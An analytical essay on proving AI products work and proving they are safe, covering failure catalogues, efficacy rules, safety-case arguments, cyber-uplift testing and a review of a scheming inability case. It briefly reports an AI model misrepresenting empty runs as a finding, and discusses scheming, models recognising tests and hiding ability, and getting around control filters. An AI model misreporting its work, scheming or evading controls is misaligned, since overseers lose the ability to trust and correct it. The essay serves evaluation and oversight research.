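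- *Impossible tasks* are ones that no AI could do. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face, though there is no sound reason to think that faces carry this information. Other tasks are impossible for lack of data. Predicting where crimes will happen would take accurate records of where they have happened, but police records depend on which victims report crimes and where officers look.
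- *Engineering failures* come from poor design, careless building or missing safeguards. Idaho built a formula to set limits on Medicaid (public health insurance) assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of data errors. When some people's allowances dropped sharply, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how the formula worked and learned only that it was a trade secret, until a court ordered its release.
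- *Post-deployment failures* appear when real conditions differ from the ones the builders planned for. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely.
- *Communication failures* are false or misleading claims. A start-up called ScaleFactor raised money for AI that could supposedly replace small businesses' accountants. Former employees said that dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

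A duty to prove efficacy would catch some of these failures more easily than others. ScaleFactor's software would have failed any trial run without the accountants. Idaho's formula would probably have failed a comparison with what a sample of recipients needed. A test with good photographs would have missed the Las Vegas problem, so the developer would have had to use the kind of photographs that officers submit. Crime prediction is the hardest case. A developer could get an excellent score by checking its forecasts against later police records, because the same bias would affect both.

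The catalogue can't show how common failure is, because a database of incidents leaves out the systems that work. The 283 failures could come from a large share of the products on the market or a small one. The catalogue also stops in 2021, before ChatGPT, and most of the paper's examples are systems that classify or score people. Raji and colleagues thought that fears about highly capable AI were often premature. That was easier to believe in 2022 than it is now, when OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as having "High" biological capability. Evidence that some products fail at simple tasks is no reason to stop testing for hazards in others that are capable enough to be dangerous.

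### What safety testing leaves out

AI developers test their models before release, but much of this testing is meant to find dangers. The AI Now Institute wants regulators to judge efficacy alongside safety, as the FDA does, partly because improving one can worsen the other. For instance, a more effective drug may have worse side effects.

The institute is particularly critical of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. It objects that the work happens out of public view, that companies choose their own methods and measures, and that testers look only for risks and vulnerabilities. If a red team spends a month trying to get bomb-making instructions out of a maths tutoring app and fails, it has learned nothing about whether the app makes pupils better at maths. The institute is therefore right that red-teaming does not show efficacy. It adds that red-teaming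 does not substantiate claims of safety either, which is too strong, since a serious attack that fails is at least some evidence of safety.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) applies a similar argument to military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, so the paper develops the institute's position more than it independently supports it. It starts from the distinction engineers make between verification and validation when they test weapons and other critical systems. Verification checks that a system meets its specifications, including those for safety, while validation checks that it does its job in the conditions where people will use it, without creating unacceptable risk.

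They argue that general capability evaluations can't replace validation. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against requirements for its type and use, and have no single test for all vehicles. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles or generic tasks does not show whether a system built on it can identify a military target. They call capability evaluations and red-teaming "a weak substitute" for the established methods, which include war games, simulations and exercises with live forces.

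In one of their examples, the Israeli military used an algorithm to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect, based on data from nearby cell towers. According to reporting they cite, the algorithm didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who didn't have one. Such a system could count phones perfectly and still get the number of people badly wrong. Validating its estimates against the number of people actually present would reveal an error that testing its phone counts would miss.

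They also criticise the US Department of Defense. Its Task Force Lima, set up to develop a way of evaluating general-purpose models for defence, relied on capability evaluations. The department followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" that has published few details of its testing methods. The Navy's chief information officer was more cautious, saying that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

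The paper's claim that the networks behind current models cannot solve tasks outside the range of their training data is out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But the distinction between capability and fitness for purpose does not depend on models being weak. A model that can do original physics may still mistranslate a noisy phone call in Arabic, and the way to find out is to test it on such calls.

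### The argument in five steps

None of these texts sets out the whole case for an efficacy burden as a formal argument, but together they support something like this:

1. Companies sell AI products by claiming that they bring some benefit.
2. Nobody has properly tested many of these claims.
3. People rely on the products, or have to live with their decisions, and suffer when the products fail.
4. The maker can test a claim more cheaply than anyone else can.
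5. So the maker should have to prove the claim before selling the product.

Companies clearly make such claims, and some are extravagant. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024), a study of AI built for impossible tasks, describes an Israeli company, Faception, that claims to tell from a picture of someone's face whether they are a terrorist, and advertises its method as "objective like blood testing". Other claims are modest and plausible, but in both cases the buyer is paying for a promised benefit.

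The evidence on testing is more mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a review by Nagendran and colleagues of studies that compared AI with clinicians at diagnosing from images. The review found 10 randomised trials and 81 non-randomised studies. The typical non-randomised study compared the AI with only four experts, and over 90% of these studies did not give full access to their data and code. More recently, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to American jobs. Only 208 of 923 occupations included a task with at least five test questions. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

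Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, counted only public benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. An occupation missing from its map may have private tests, or public ones that are now too easy. So the figures support only a narrower version of the second step, that outsiders have no good current test of what AI can do in most occupations.

Some people have suffered badly when AI products failed. A tenant-screening company flagged Davone Jackson with a false arrest record. He lost his chance of low-income housing and lived in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter for nearly a year. Michigan used a fraud detector that led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people who had claimed unemployment benefit. But plenty of AI products can't do this kind of damage. If an app writes dull birthday poems, its customers lose a few dollars. The third step therefore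 supports a burden of proof for products that affect someone's health, freedom, income or home, but gives little reason to impose one on everything that contains AI. The AI Now Institute seems to accept this, since it suggests adjusting the rigour of evaluation to where a product will be used.

The maker is probably the cheapest tester. Suppose a sound trial of a hospital product costs $500,000 and 200 hospitals want to buy it. The maker can run one trial, while the hospitals would spend $100 million if each ran its own. Most hospitals would run none, because each would hope that another would pay. The maker also knows how the product works, which outsiders may not be able to find out, as the ACLU discovered in Idaho.

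But the maker does not know everything about the places where people will use its product. Outside researchers found that a widely used sepsis predictor worked poorly in a hospital setting its developer had not tested. The maker can probably provide evidence most easily that a product can work at all, but each buyer is better placed to check that it works locally.

Makers also have an incentive to choose tests their products will pass. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people did. Outside researchers found that the claim did not hold when judges saw whole documents or compared the software with expert translators. To counter this incentive in drug regulation, FDA staff agree on trial endpoints with the company. An AI rule likewise could not leave the choice of test to developers alone.

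Even if the first four steps hold, the conclusion that proof must come *before* sale needs more support. Raji and colleagues see a lot of promise in existing laws that hold companies responsible for their products after sale, because a product that doesn't work is a familiar legal problem. They also describe the limits of these laws. A buyer who sues for breach of warranty can usually recover only about what the product cost. Someone injured by a defective product can sue without having bought it, but as of 2022 no such case over defective software had ended in a verdict against the maker. Jackson's year in a motel would be hard to remedy through either kind of lawsuit.

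Requiring proof before sale also produces knowledge. The AI Now Institute draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Lawsuits produce evidence too, but slowly, and only about products that have already gone wrong. The critics spend much less time on whether these advantages justify making people wait for useful products.

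They also want different rules. Raji and colleagues say that adequate assessment of whether a system works should be "a minimum requirement for mass deployment", without saying that a government agency must approve it. The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI regulator. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, whom Sharma cites, concluded that systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do should count as "presumptively illegitimate" until developers justify them, which in effect puts the burden of proof on developers. In early 2024 a group of Democratic senators and representatives asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing unless someone proved both that it met standards for effectiveness and accuracy and that it did not discriminate.

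### Whether buyers can judge for themselves

One objection is that buyers already test whether products are useful. Businesses run pilots, compare suppliers and stop paying for software that doesn't help. The cancer centre MD Anderson cancelled its contract for IBM's Watson after years of disappointing work, but only after the project had cost $62 million. Buyers also don't always act on bad results. New York's transport authority reportedly had a 100% error rate in a trial of facial recognition and carried on with the programme.

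The critics' main reply is that someone other than the buyer often has the most to lose. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system, who obtain it and decide how to apply it, from its subjects, the people they use it on. Users are typically employers, banks, insurers and police forces, while subjects are typically job applicants, borrowers, patients and suspects. The subjects often don't know that an AI system is involved and couldn't refuse it if they did.

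A cheating scandal in Britain shows how much the two groups' interests can differ. In 2014 the BBC uncovered organised cheating on English tests that international students took for their visas. The testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to look for people who had taken the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check these results and did not at first consult anyone who had it. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates applied to the "invalid" results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong. Of 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won.

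For an official who wanted to catch cheats, this system may have looked like a success. Ordinary commercial incentives can have the same effect. If screening software wrongly rejects one of a landlord's ten good applicants, the landlord loses almost nothing because nine remain, but the rejected applicant may lose a home. The landlord could be satisfied with the software for years and never have a reason to find out how often it is wrong.

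Patients don't usually choose their own prescription drugs either, so AI isn't the only product chosen by someone other than the person it affects. But a doctor has a professional duty to the patient, which is much stronger than a landlord's duty to an applicant, and an insurer can refuse to pay for a drug that it doesn't think works. The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence and points out that AI has no real equivalent.

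The distinction also affects what a developer should have to prove. A test of the ETS system that counted only the cheats it caught would have ignored the people it falsely accused. Indiana's automated welfare system increased application denials by 54%, which an official trying to cut spending could have recorded as a benefit. The AI Now Institute therefore wants measures of efficacy to include benefits to society, not just profit or growth. The endpoint for a system that judges people should include how often it judges them wrongly.

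The objection is stronger when the buyer and the subject are the same, as when a software company buys a coding assistant for its own engineers, who will notice if the code doesn't run. But even people who use a product on themselves can't always tell whether it works. The diabetics who wrote thank-you letters for Banbar before dying of their disease had bought it for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is in a similar position, because reassuring advice feels the same whether it is right or wrong. Market testing works best when buyers can see failures quickly and are the ones harmed by them.

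### Products with no single purpose

A company that sells a headache pill has told the FDA what to test, but a company that sells a general-purpose model may not have told anyone what to test. Customers will use the model for thousands of tasks, such as writing essays, planning holidays and searching contracts, and no trial could cover them all. Mercor's list of American jobs alone contains 18,797 tasks.

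The AI Now Institute concedes much of this. It says that a general-purpose system is hard to evaluate for safety or efficacy because nobody knows its full range of uses, and that its makers are less likely to make specific, testable claims. It thinks FDA-style rules best suit applications, such as a product that screens tenants or summarises medical notes. For the underlying model, it would require at least clear documentation, including of the training data, so that companies can evaluate the applications they build on it. It suggests that rules on systemic risk in finance may be a better guide than drug law for the rest.

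This retreat is sensible but may go further than it needs to. Some statements about general-purpose models are too vague to test. Anthropic describes its latest models as "designed to tackle the most daunting technical challenges", and no trial could prove that false. But OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. A tester could give the model 1,000 forms and count the mistakes. OpenAI publishes a related result, a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use called OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. A law could require developers to support each specific claim with this kind of test, without requiring them to prove that the model is good for everything.

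If the burden of proof covered only explicit claims, a developer could escape most of it by claiming less, and would lose very few customers. A drug company that claims less usually shrinks its market, but a general-purpose chatbot can answer medical questions whether or not its developer advertises it for medicine.

Placing the duty on applications does not close this loophole, because someone who types symptoms into a general chatbot isn't using a separate application. A regulator could close it by treating widespread, predictable uses as intended ones, whatever the developer says about them. The regulator would have to judge which uses count, but the list would be much shorter than a list of every possible use, and developers can see from their own records what people ask for.

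### What general ability shows about one use

The critics wrote much of this when AI was much worse, so their criticism may be out of date. The Remote Labor Index is good evidence for that view. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and video animation, and human reviewers compare the results with professionals' work without knowing which is which. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports that the best score was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025 and that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November, about sixteen times the best score a little over a year earlier.

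Anyone who still says that AI in general doesn't work is wrong. But a buyer or regulator usually has to judge AI for a particular job, and an average over many jobs can hide large differences between them. A model could score 41.3% overall by succeeding on 80% of the projects in half the fields and 2.6% in the other half, which would make it a bargain for some customers and nearly useless to others.

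Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). It graded them on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

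In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of its runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's style. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

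Newer models arrived within weeks, and Epoch repeated the exercise. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A company choosing between them on general ability alone could therefore easily have picked the one that was much worse at this kind of work.

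One model can even lead another overall but trail it in a particular field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the same general index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and biology, but did badly at software engineering.

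Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, includes an example of how a capable system can answer correctly and still let a client down. A woman who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break covering up to $250,000 of profit. It did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale ran late. A good accountant would have told her about the deadline, but the agent would have received full marks on a test that graded only the answer to her question.

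A model's general ability is still relevant evidence. As with drugs, a successful test is more convincing when a larger share of the candidates work. So as models improve, developers may need less evidence for each new use, and regulators could reasonably ask for less. But buyers would still need a test, because even if half of all proposed uses work, a buyer who skips it has an even chance of choosing one that doesn't.

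Some of the failures that Raji and colleagues catalogued should also become rarer as models improve. They describe a Google search feature that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do, because its language model handled negation badly. Current models handle negation much better. But more capable models would still lack data on crimes that nobody reported, and a police officer could still upload a blurred photograph.

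Epoch has in effect applied an efficacy rule to itself. It dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. It still uses people for the tasks where the same model failed. Epoch could make these decisions because it wrote the standards, did the testing and would have been embarrassed by bad charts. A tenant whose landlord buys screening software can't set the standards or do the testing, and has to depend on whatever evidence the maker chose or was required to produce.

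## Arguments that a model cannot do serious harm

Davone Jackson lost his chance at a home because a screening product worked badly. But a product can also hurt people when it works well. For example, a criminal could use a model that is excellent at finding software flaws to break into a hospital's computers.

### The case for a hazard burden

The argument for making developers rule out serious harms has four premises. Some of the harms would be vast and irreversible. They would fall on people who never chose the product. Buyers have little reason to check for them. And regulators can draw up a short list of them in advance, even though nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model.

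*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) covers harms on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Fines come only after such harm is done, and a recall may be impossible. A developer that lets anyone download a model can't withdraw it later, because people can copy it and pass it on (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*).

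But the size of a harm is not evidence of how likely it is. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that if an existential catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of one seems to outweigh everything else. No developer could prove that the chance is zero. British safety regulation deals with this problem by requiring companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They can stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. So the first premise supports a strict limit on risk, but not a requirement that developers prove there is none.

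The second premise points to a real difference from drugs. A patient who takes a new drug accepts its side effects in the hope of getting better, but the victim of a cyberattack never accepted the risks of the model the attacker used. However, Jackson didn't choose the software that flagged him either, so the premise isn't specific to catastrophes. In a cyberattack, the attacker does the harm, and strangers can also benefit from the same models if defenders use them to fix flaws. These are good reasons not to put all the blame on the developer, but weaker reasons to excuse it from finding out what its model can do.

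A company that buys a coding model gains from better code and usually loses nothing if a criminal uses the same model against someone else. The criminal is also a buyer, and wants the dangerous ability. Some buyers have a reason to check a model's safety. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company that wants an AI agent to write the code for robots that work beside people. The company would need evidence about the underlying model for its own safety case, but developers of the most advanced models do not currently offer their customers such evidence, so even a careful buyer depends on the developer.

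The fourth premise avoids the main difficulty of applying efficacy rules to general-purpose models, because a list of hazards can be far shorter than a list of uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names fewer than ten kinds of dangerous ability, including manipulation, deception, acting without human control, and helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI companies already work from lists like this. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, every member of the forum has published a safety framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

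Critics reply that such lists reflect speculation and the interests of the companies that write them. The charge of speculation was easier to make in 2024, when Goemans and colleagues themselves described attacks by autonomous AI as speculative. By 2026 AI agents were completing long simulated attacks, so the charge is out of date, at least for cyberattacks.

The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss. A warning that a model could help build weapons also advertises how powerful the model is, which is Lee Vinsel's complaint about "criti-hype". A list of catastrophes can also draw attention away from the harms that a company's products cause every day. Feakins and colleagues point out that some definitions leave out the psychological harm that a flattering chatbot might do, because it would not kill thousands of people. They ask who should decide which hazards count. Developers probably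 shouldn't decide alone, but a list that serves a company's interests can be incomplete and still be right about the hazards it includes. The remedy is to let others add hazards while testing continues for those already listed.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Once someone has named a hazard, the developer needs a way to argue that its model won't cause it. Clymer and colleagues adapted the safety case, which British nuclear regulators introduced in 1965 and which aviation and railways also use. They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds and explained them with a robber and a diamond:

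- An *inability argument* is that the robber couldn't steal the diamond in any circumstances, for instance because the robber is a baby who can't walk yet.
- A *control argument* is that the robber could steal it but is in jail. For AI, the jail might be a monitoring system that blocks dangerous answers.
- A *trustworthiness argument* is that the robber could steal it but is firmly committed to obeying the law.
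- A *deference argument* is that a reliable security manager says the diamond is safe. For AI, the manager would be another AI system with better judgement than human regulators.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. They rated tests for dangerous capabilities, the usual evidence for inability, as practical and potentially strong. But they gave these tests the lowest rating for use on very capable systems, because an AI that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

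The inability argument is the simplest because it doesn't depend on safeguards or on how the model tends to behave. That also makes it demanding, since the conclusion has to hold even if someone removes every restriction. Control arguments have the same structure, in that a developer who relies on a filter has to show that users and the model are unable to get around it.

### A cyberattack worked through the template

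Goemans and colleagues turned the inability argument into a template for cyberattacks. Some of them worked at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They started with the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and broke it down into claims specific enough to test. One of their examples concerns an attack on critical infrastructure, such as a water company:

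1. The developer chooses *risk models*, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Here the attacker is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is to find and exploit flaws in the water company's software.
2. It picks *proxy tasks*, safe tasks that stand in for steps towards the real harm. These are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them.
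3. It sets a threshold for each set. The template ranks attackers by skill, and the next rank up is the "cybersecurity apprentice", with one to three years of professional experience. The model must not raise the analyst to the apprentice's level.
4. It chooses *evaluation settings*. People can attempt the puzzles with the model's help, or the model can attempt them as an agent, alone or with hints from a tester. The agent matters because an attacker with some technical skill could build one that is more capable than the attacker using a chatbot.
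5. It runs the tests and compares the results with the thresholds.
6. It reasons back up to the broad claim. If the model stays below the thresholds in every setting, it can't give this attacker the help in question. If the same is true for every risk model, it poses no unacceptable risk from conventional cyberattacks.

Suppose a developer uses 40 puzzles of each kind and gets these invented results:

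| | Flaws found (of 40) | Flaws exploited (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with a search engine | 6 | 4 |
| Non-experts with the model | 9 | 5 |
| The model as an agent, with hints | 8 | 3 |
| Apprentices with a search engine | 18 | 14 |

With the model's help, non-experts found 50% more flaws but remained far below the apprentices, so the argument succeeds. In the template, "uplift" means reaching a higher rank, so smaller gains don't count. The test can't show whether they should count, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

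RAND, a research organisation, ran an experiment of this sort for AISI and described it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the estimates of how much AI helped with whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

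A developer could cite this result in an inability argument, but such an argument has to hold without safeguards. Half of the people with AI found that the model sometimes refused to answer, so the experiment measured the models' safeguards along with their ability.

To prove that a model can't do serious harm, a developer needs four premises in addition to clean test results: that the risk models cover the important routes to harm, that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real ones, that the testers brought out the model's best performance, and that nothing after release will make the model capable of serious harm. Goemans and colleagues treated each claim in the template as either true or false, and suggested that later work attach probabilities. If a developer is 90% sure of each premise, and the premises are independent, it can be only about 66% sure of all four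 (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). To be 99% sure of all four, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each. A false premise would leave the developer without a proof, though it wouldn't mean that the model is dangerous.

### Routes that the risk models miss

To support the first premise, a developer can use risk models from outside specialists or ask them to check its own. It can also consult national cybersecurity agencies, since governments keep some attack methods secret.

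Goemans and colleagues propose testing only the "easiest" routes to harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with the simplest harmful attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the same tasks are easy for AI and for people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. Goemans and colleagues' template also focuses on skill, so it could miss an increase in the number of attacks. A model might add nothing to the skills of a gang of apprentices but let them attack ten times as many companies. Goemans and colleagues recognised this gap and called for a framework that covers scale.

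Nobody can write a risk model for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet. For such attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues admit that an attack could do harm before the company responds, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product.

Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template on formal grounds, because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument connecting the two. The flaw is also practical, because monitoring shows that a company is ready to react but is not evidence that the danger is absent, just as smoke alarms don't show that a building is free of fire risk.

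### Proxy tasks that mislead

The second premise holds as long as any model that fails the puzzles would also fail at the real attack, even if some models that pass would fail at it too. Easy proxy tasks are therefore useful, because a model that can't do them is unlikely to succeed at a harder attack.

In AISI's more realistic tests, a model has to attack simulated networks called "cyber ranges". AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes seven. The networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside. A model that failed even under these conditions would probably fail against a defended company.

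Failing a proxy task does not show that a model cannot do serious harm if the proxy is harder than the real task or tests something else. Capture-the-flag puzzles usually give full marks or none, so a model that completes nine-tenths of an attack and leaves the last step to its user could score the same as one that does nothing. A developer eager to release a model may also choose tasks that the model is bad at.

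Experts can check whether the tasks resemble the real steps. Experiments with people of known skill can show what scores a non-expert or an apprentice gets, as in the invented example. But volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. If apprentices put in little effort, the threshold set by their scores will be too low and a harmless model may fail. If non-experts lose interest halfway through, the study will understate how much the model could help a determined non-expert.

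### Bringing out the model's best performance

A low score might reflect a poor test rather than a weak model. Testers try to rule this out through elicitation, in which they use many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it (train it further on worked examples of the task). Goemans and colleagues recommend continuing until further effort brings little improvement, then giving the records to an independent reviewer. The effort should match what the attacker could do. A few good prompts might be enough to estimate what an amateur could achieve with the model, but a government could train it on a private collection of software flaws that no tester has seen.

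More recent work shows that test results depend heavily on a simpler factor, how long a model can keep working. Testers usually limit this by capping the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its set of narrow cyber tests only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

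The token cap can change the conclusion of a safety case. AISI measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task would take an expert. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. If the danger line were at two hours, a developer who used the smaller budget would report that the model was well below it, while an attacker who paid for the larger budget would have a model well above it. AISI now tests at several budgets and recommends reporting the full curve of score against budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

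A model that recognises a test may also not show its full ability.

### What can change after release

A safety case describes a model on the day of the test, but people keep building tools for it afterwards. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought testers would probably never find the best supporting software for a task, so they recommended a margin of safety. If a model fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task, a modest improvement won't make it dangerous. They thought GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that developers would still need a large margin because better tools might appear.

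RAND's follow-up shows how quickly things can change. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the hacking challenges from the earlier trial to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run programs on a computer. The people in the earlier trial had chatbots and eight hours. Claude Code solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using plain instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking.

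Both the models and the tool were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tool contributed. The 2025 models might have done much better with it, or might still have failed. This uncertainty weakens an inability argument based on the first trial, because that argument requires evidence that better tools wouldn't have changed the result.

The model can change too. AISI tested one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both cyber ranges. A safety case based on the earlier version would have been wrong about the newer one.

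A developer that publishes a model for download needs a larger safety margin than one that runs it on its own servers, because a downloaded model can't be withdrawn if new tools make it dangerous. Even withdrawing a closed model might give defenders only a few months before attackers could download something similar. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable downloadable model for cyberattacks that it had tested, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months.

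### What safety engineers found in a real case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

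*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a review by six people, including Barrett and Bloomfield, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The paper praises the safety case as unusually explicit but finds gaps in every part of the argument. The tests, which used proxy tasks, gave "moderate" confirmation that Gemini did badly at the skills they measured, but only "weak" confirmation that it would lack those skills in actual use. They therefore supported a much narrower claim than the one the company needed.

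The reviewers also looked for routes to severe harm that required little stealth. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and to a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. Both were accidents, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, but not that a saboteur could rely on this happening. The Knight Capital loss also falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the financial threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike crash is enough to cast doubt on Google DeepMind's claim that people under normal oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, which the company supported with little more than an intuition.

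The case's scope was also unclear. It didn't define severe harm or explain whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It was meant for "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also noted that the company was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe. Such a case therefore needs to specify the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

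The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a real decision to deploy a model, although the case may have been only a research exercise. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of authors who want to show that it is safe. Their verdict is therefore probably harsher than a neutral reviewer's. But they thought the gaps in the case reflected the state of the field, not carelessness by one company. More broadly, they concluded that tests of a model's behaviour can't justify a high-stakes release on their own, and they wanted evidence about how the company builds and supervises its models as well.

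Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of the whole approach begun by Clymer and colleagues. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. AI developers tend to test a finished model and call it safe if they can't find a problem. For some hazards they could do better. A developer that had kept information about dangerous viruses out of the training data could explain why its model failed a biology test, which would make the failure more convincing evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This would be much harder for cyberattacks, because customers pay for the same programming skill that helps an attacker.

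In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that traditional safety cases assume a stable design that engineers understand, while AI developers train a model and then discover what it can do. They propose safety cases that developers update continually with new test results. Such updates would help with a product like ChatGPT Health, where OpenAI replaced one of the underlying models after two weeks.

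Barrett and colleagues worry that, with frequent updates, time pressure and AI-written documents could produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody properly understands. They suggest that whoever approves a release should have to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would undermine it. They designed tests of this understanding for their imaginary robot company, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

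### When a model passes the dangerous tests

In its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, AISI recommended the template for systems with low enough abilities, not as a permanent solution, and said that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's scores approached the thresholds. Near a threshold, small errors in the choice of tasks or the quality of elicitation could change the conclusion.

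By 2026 the best models had passed that point on AISI's cyber tests. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token cap. Each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Its newer version completed the 32-step corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. AISI cautions that these results don't show how models would do against real, defended systems.

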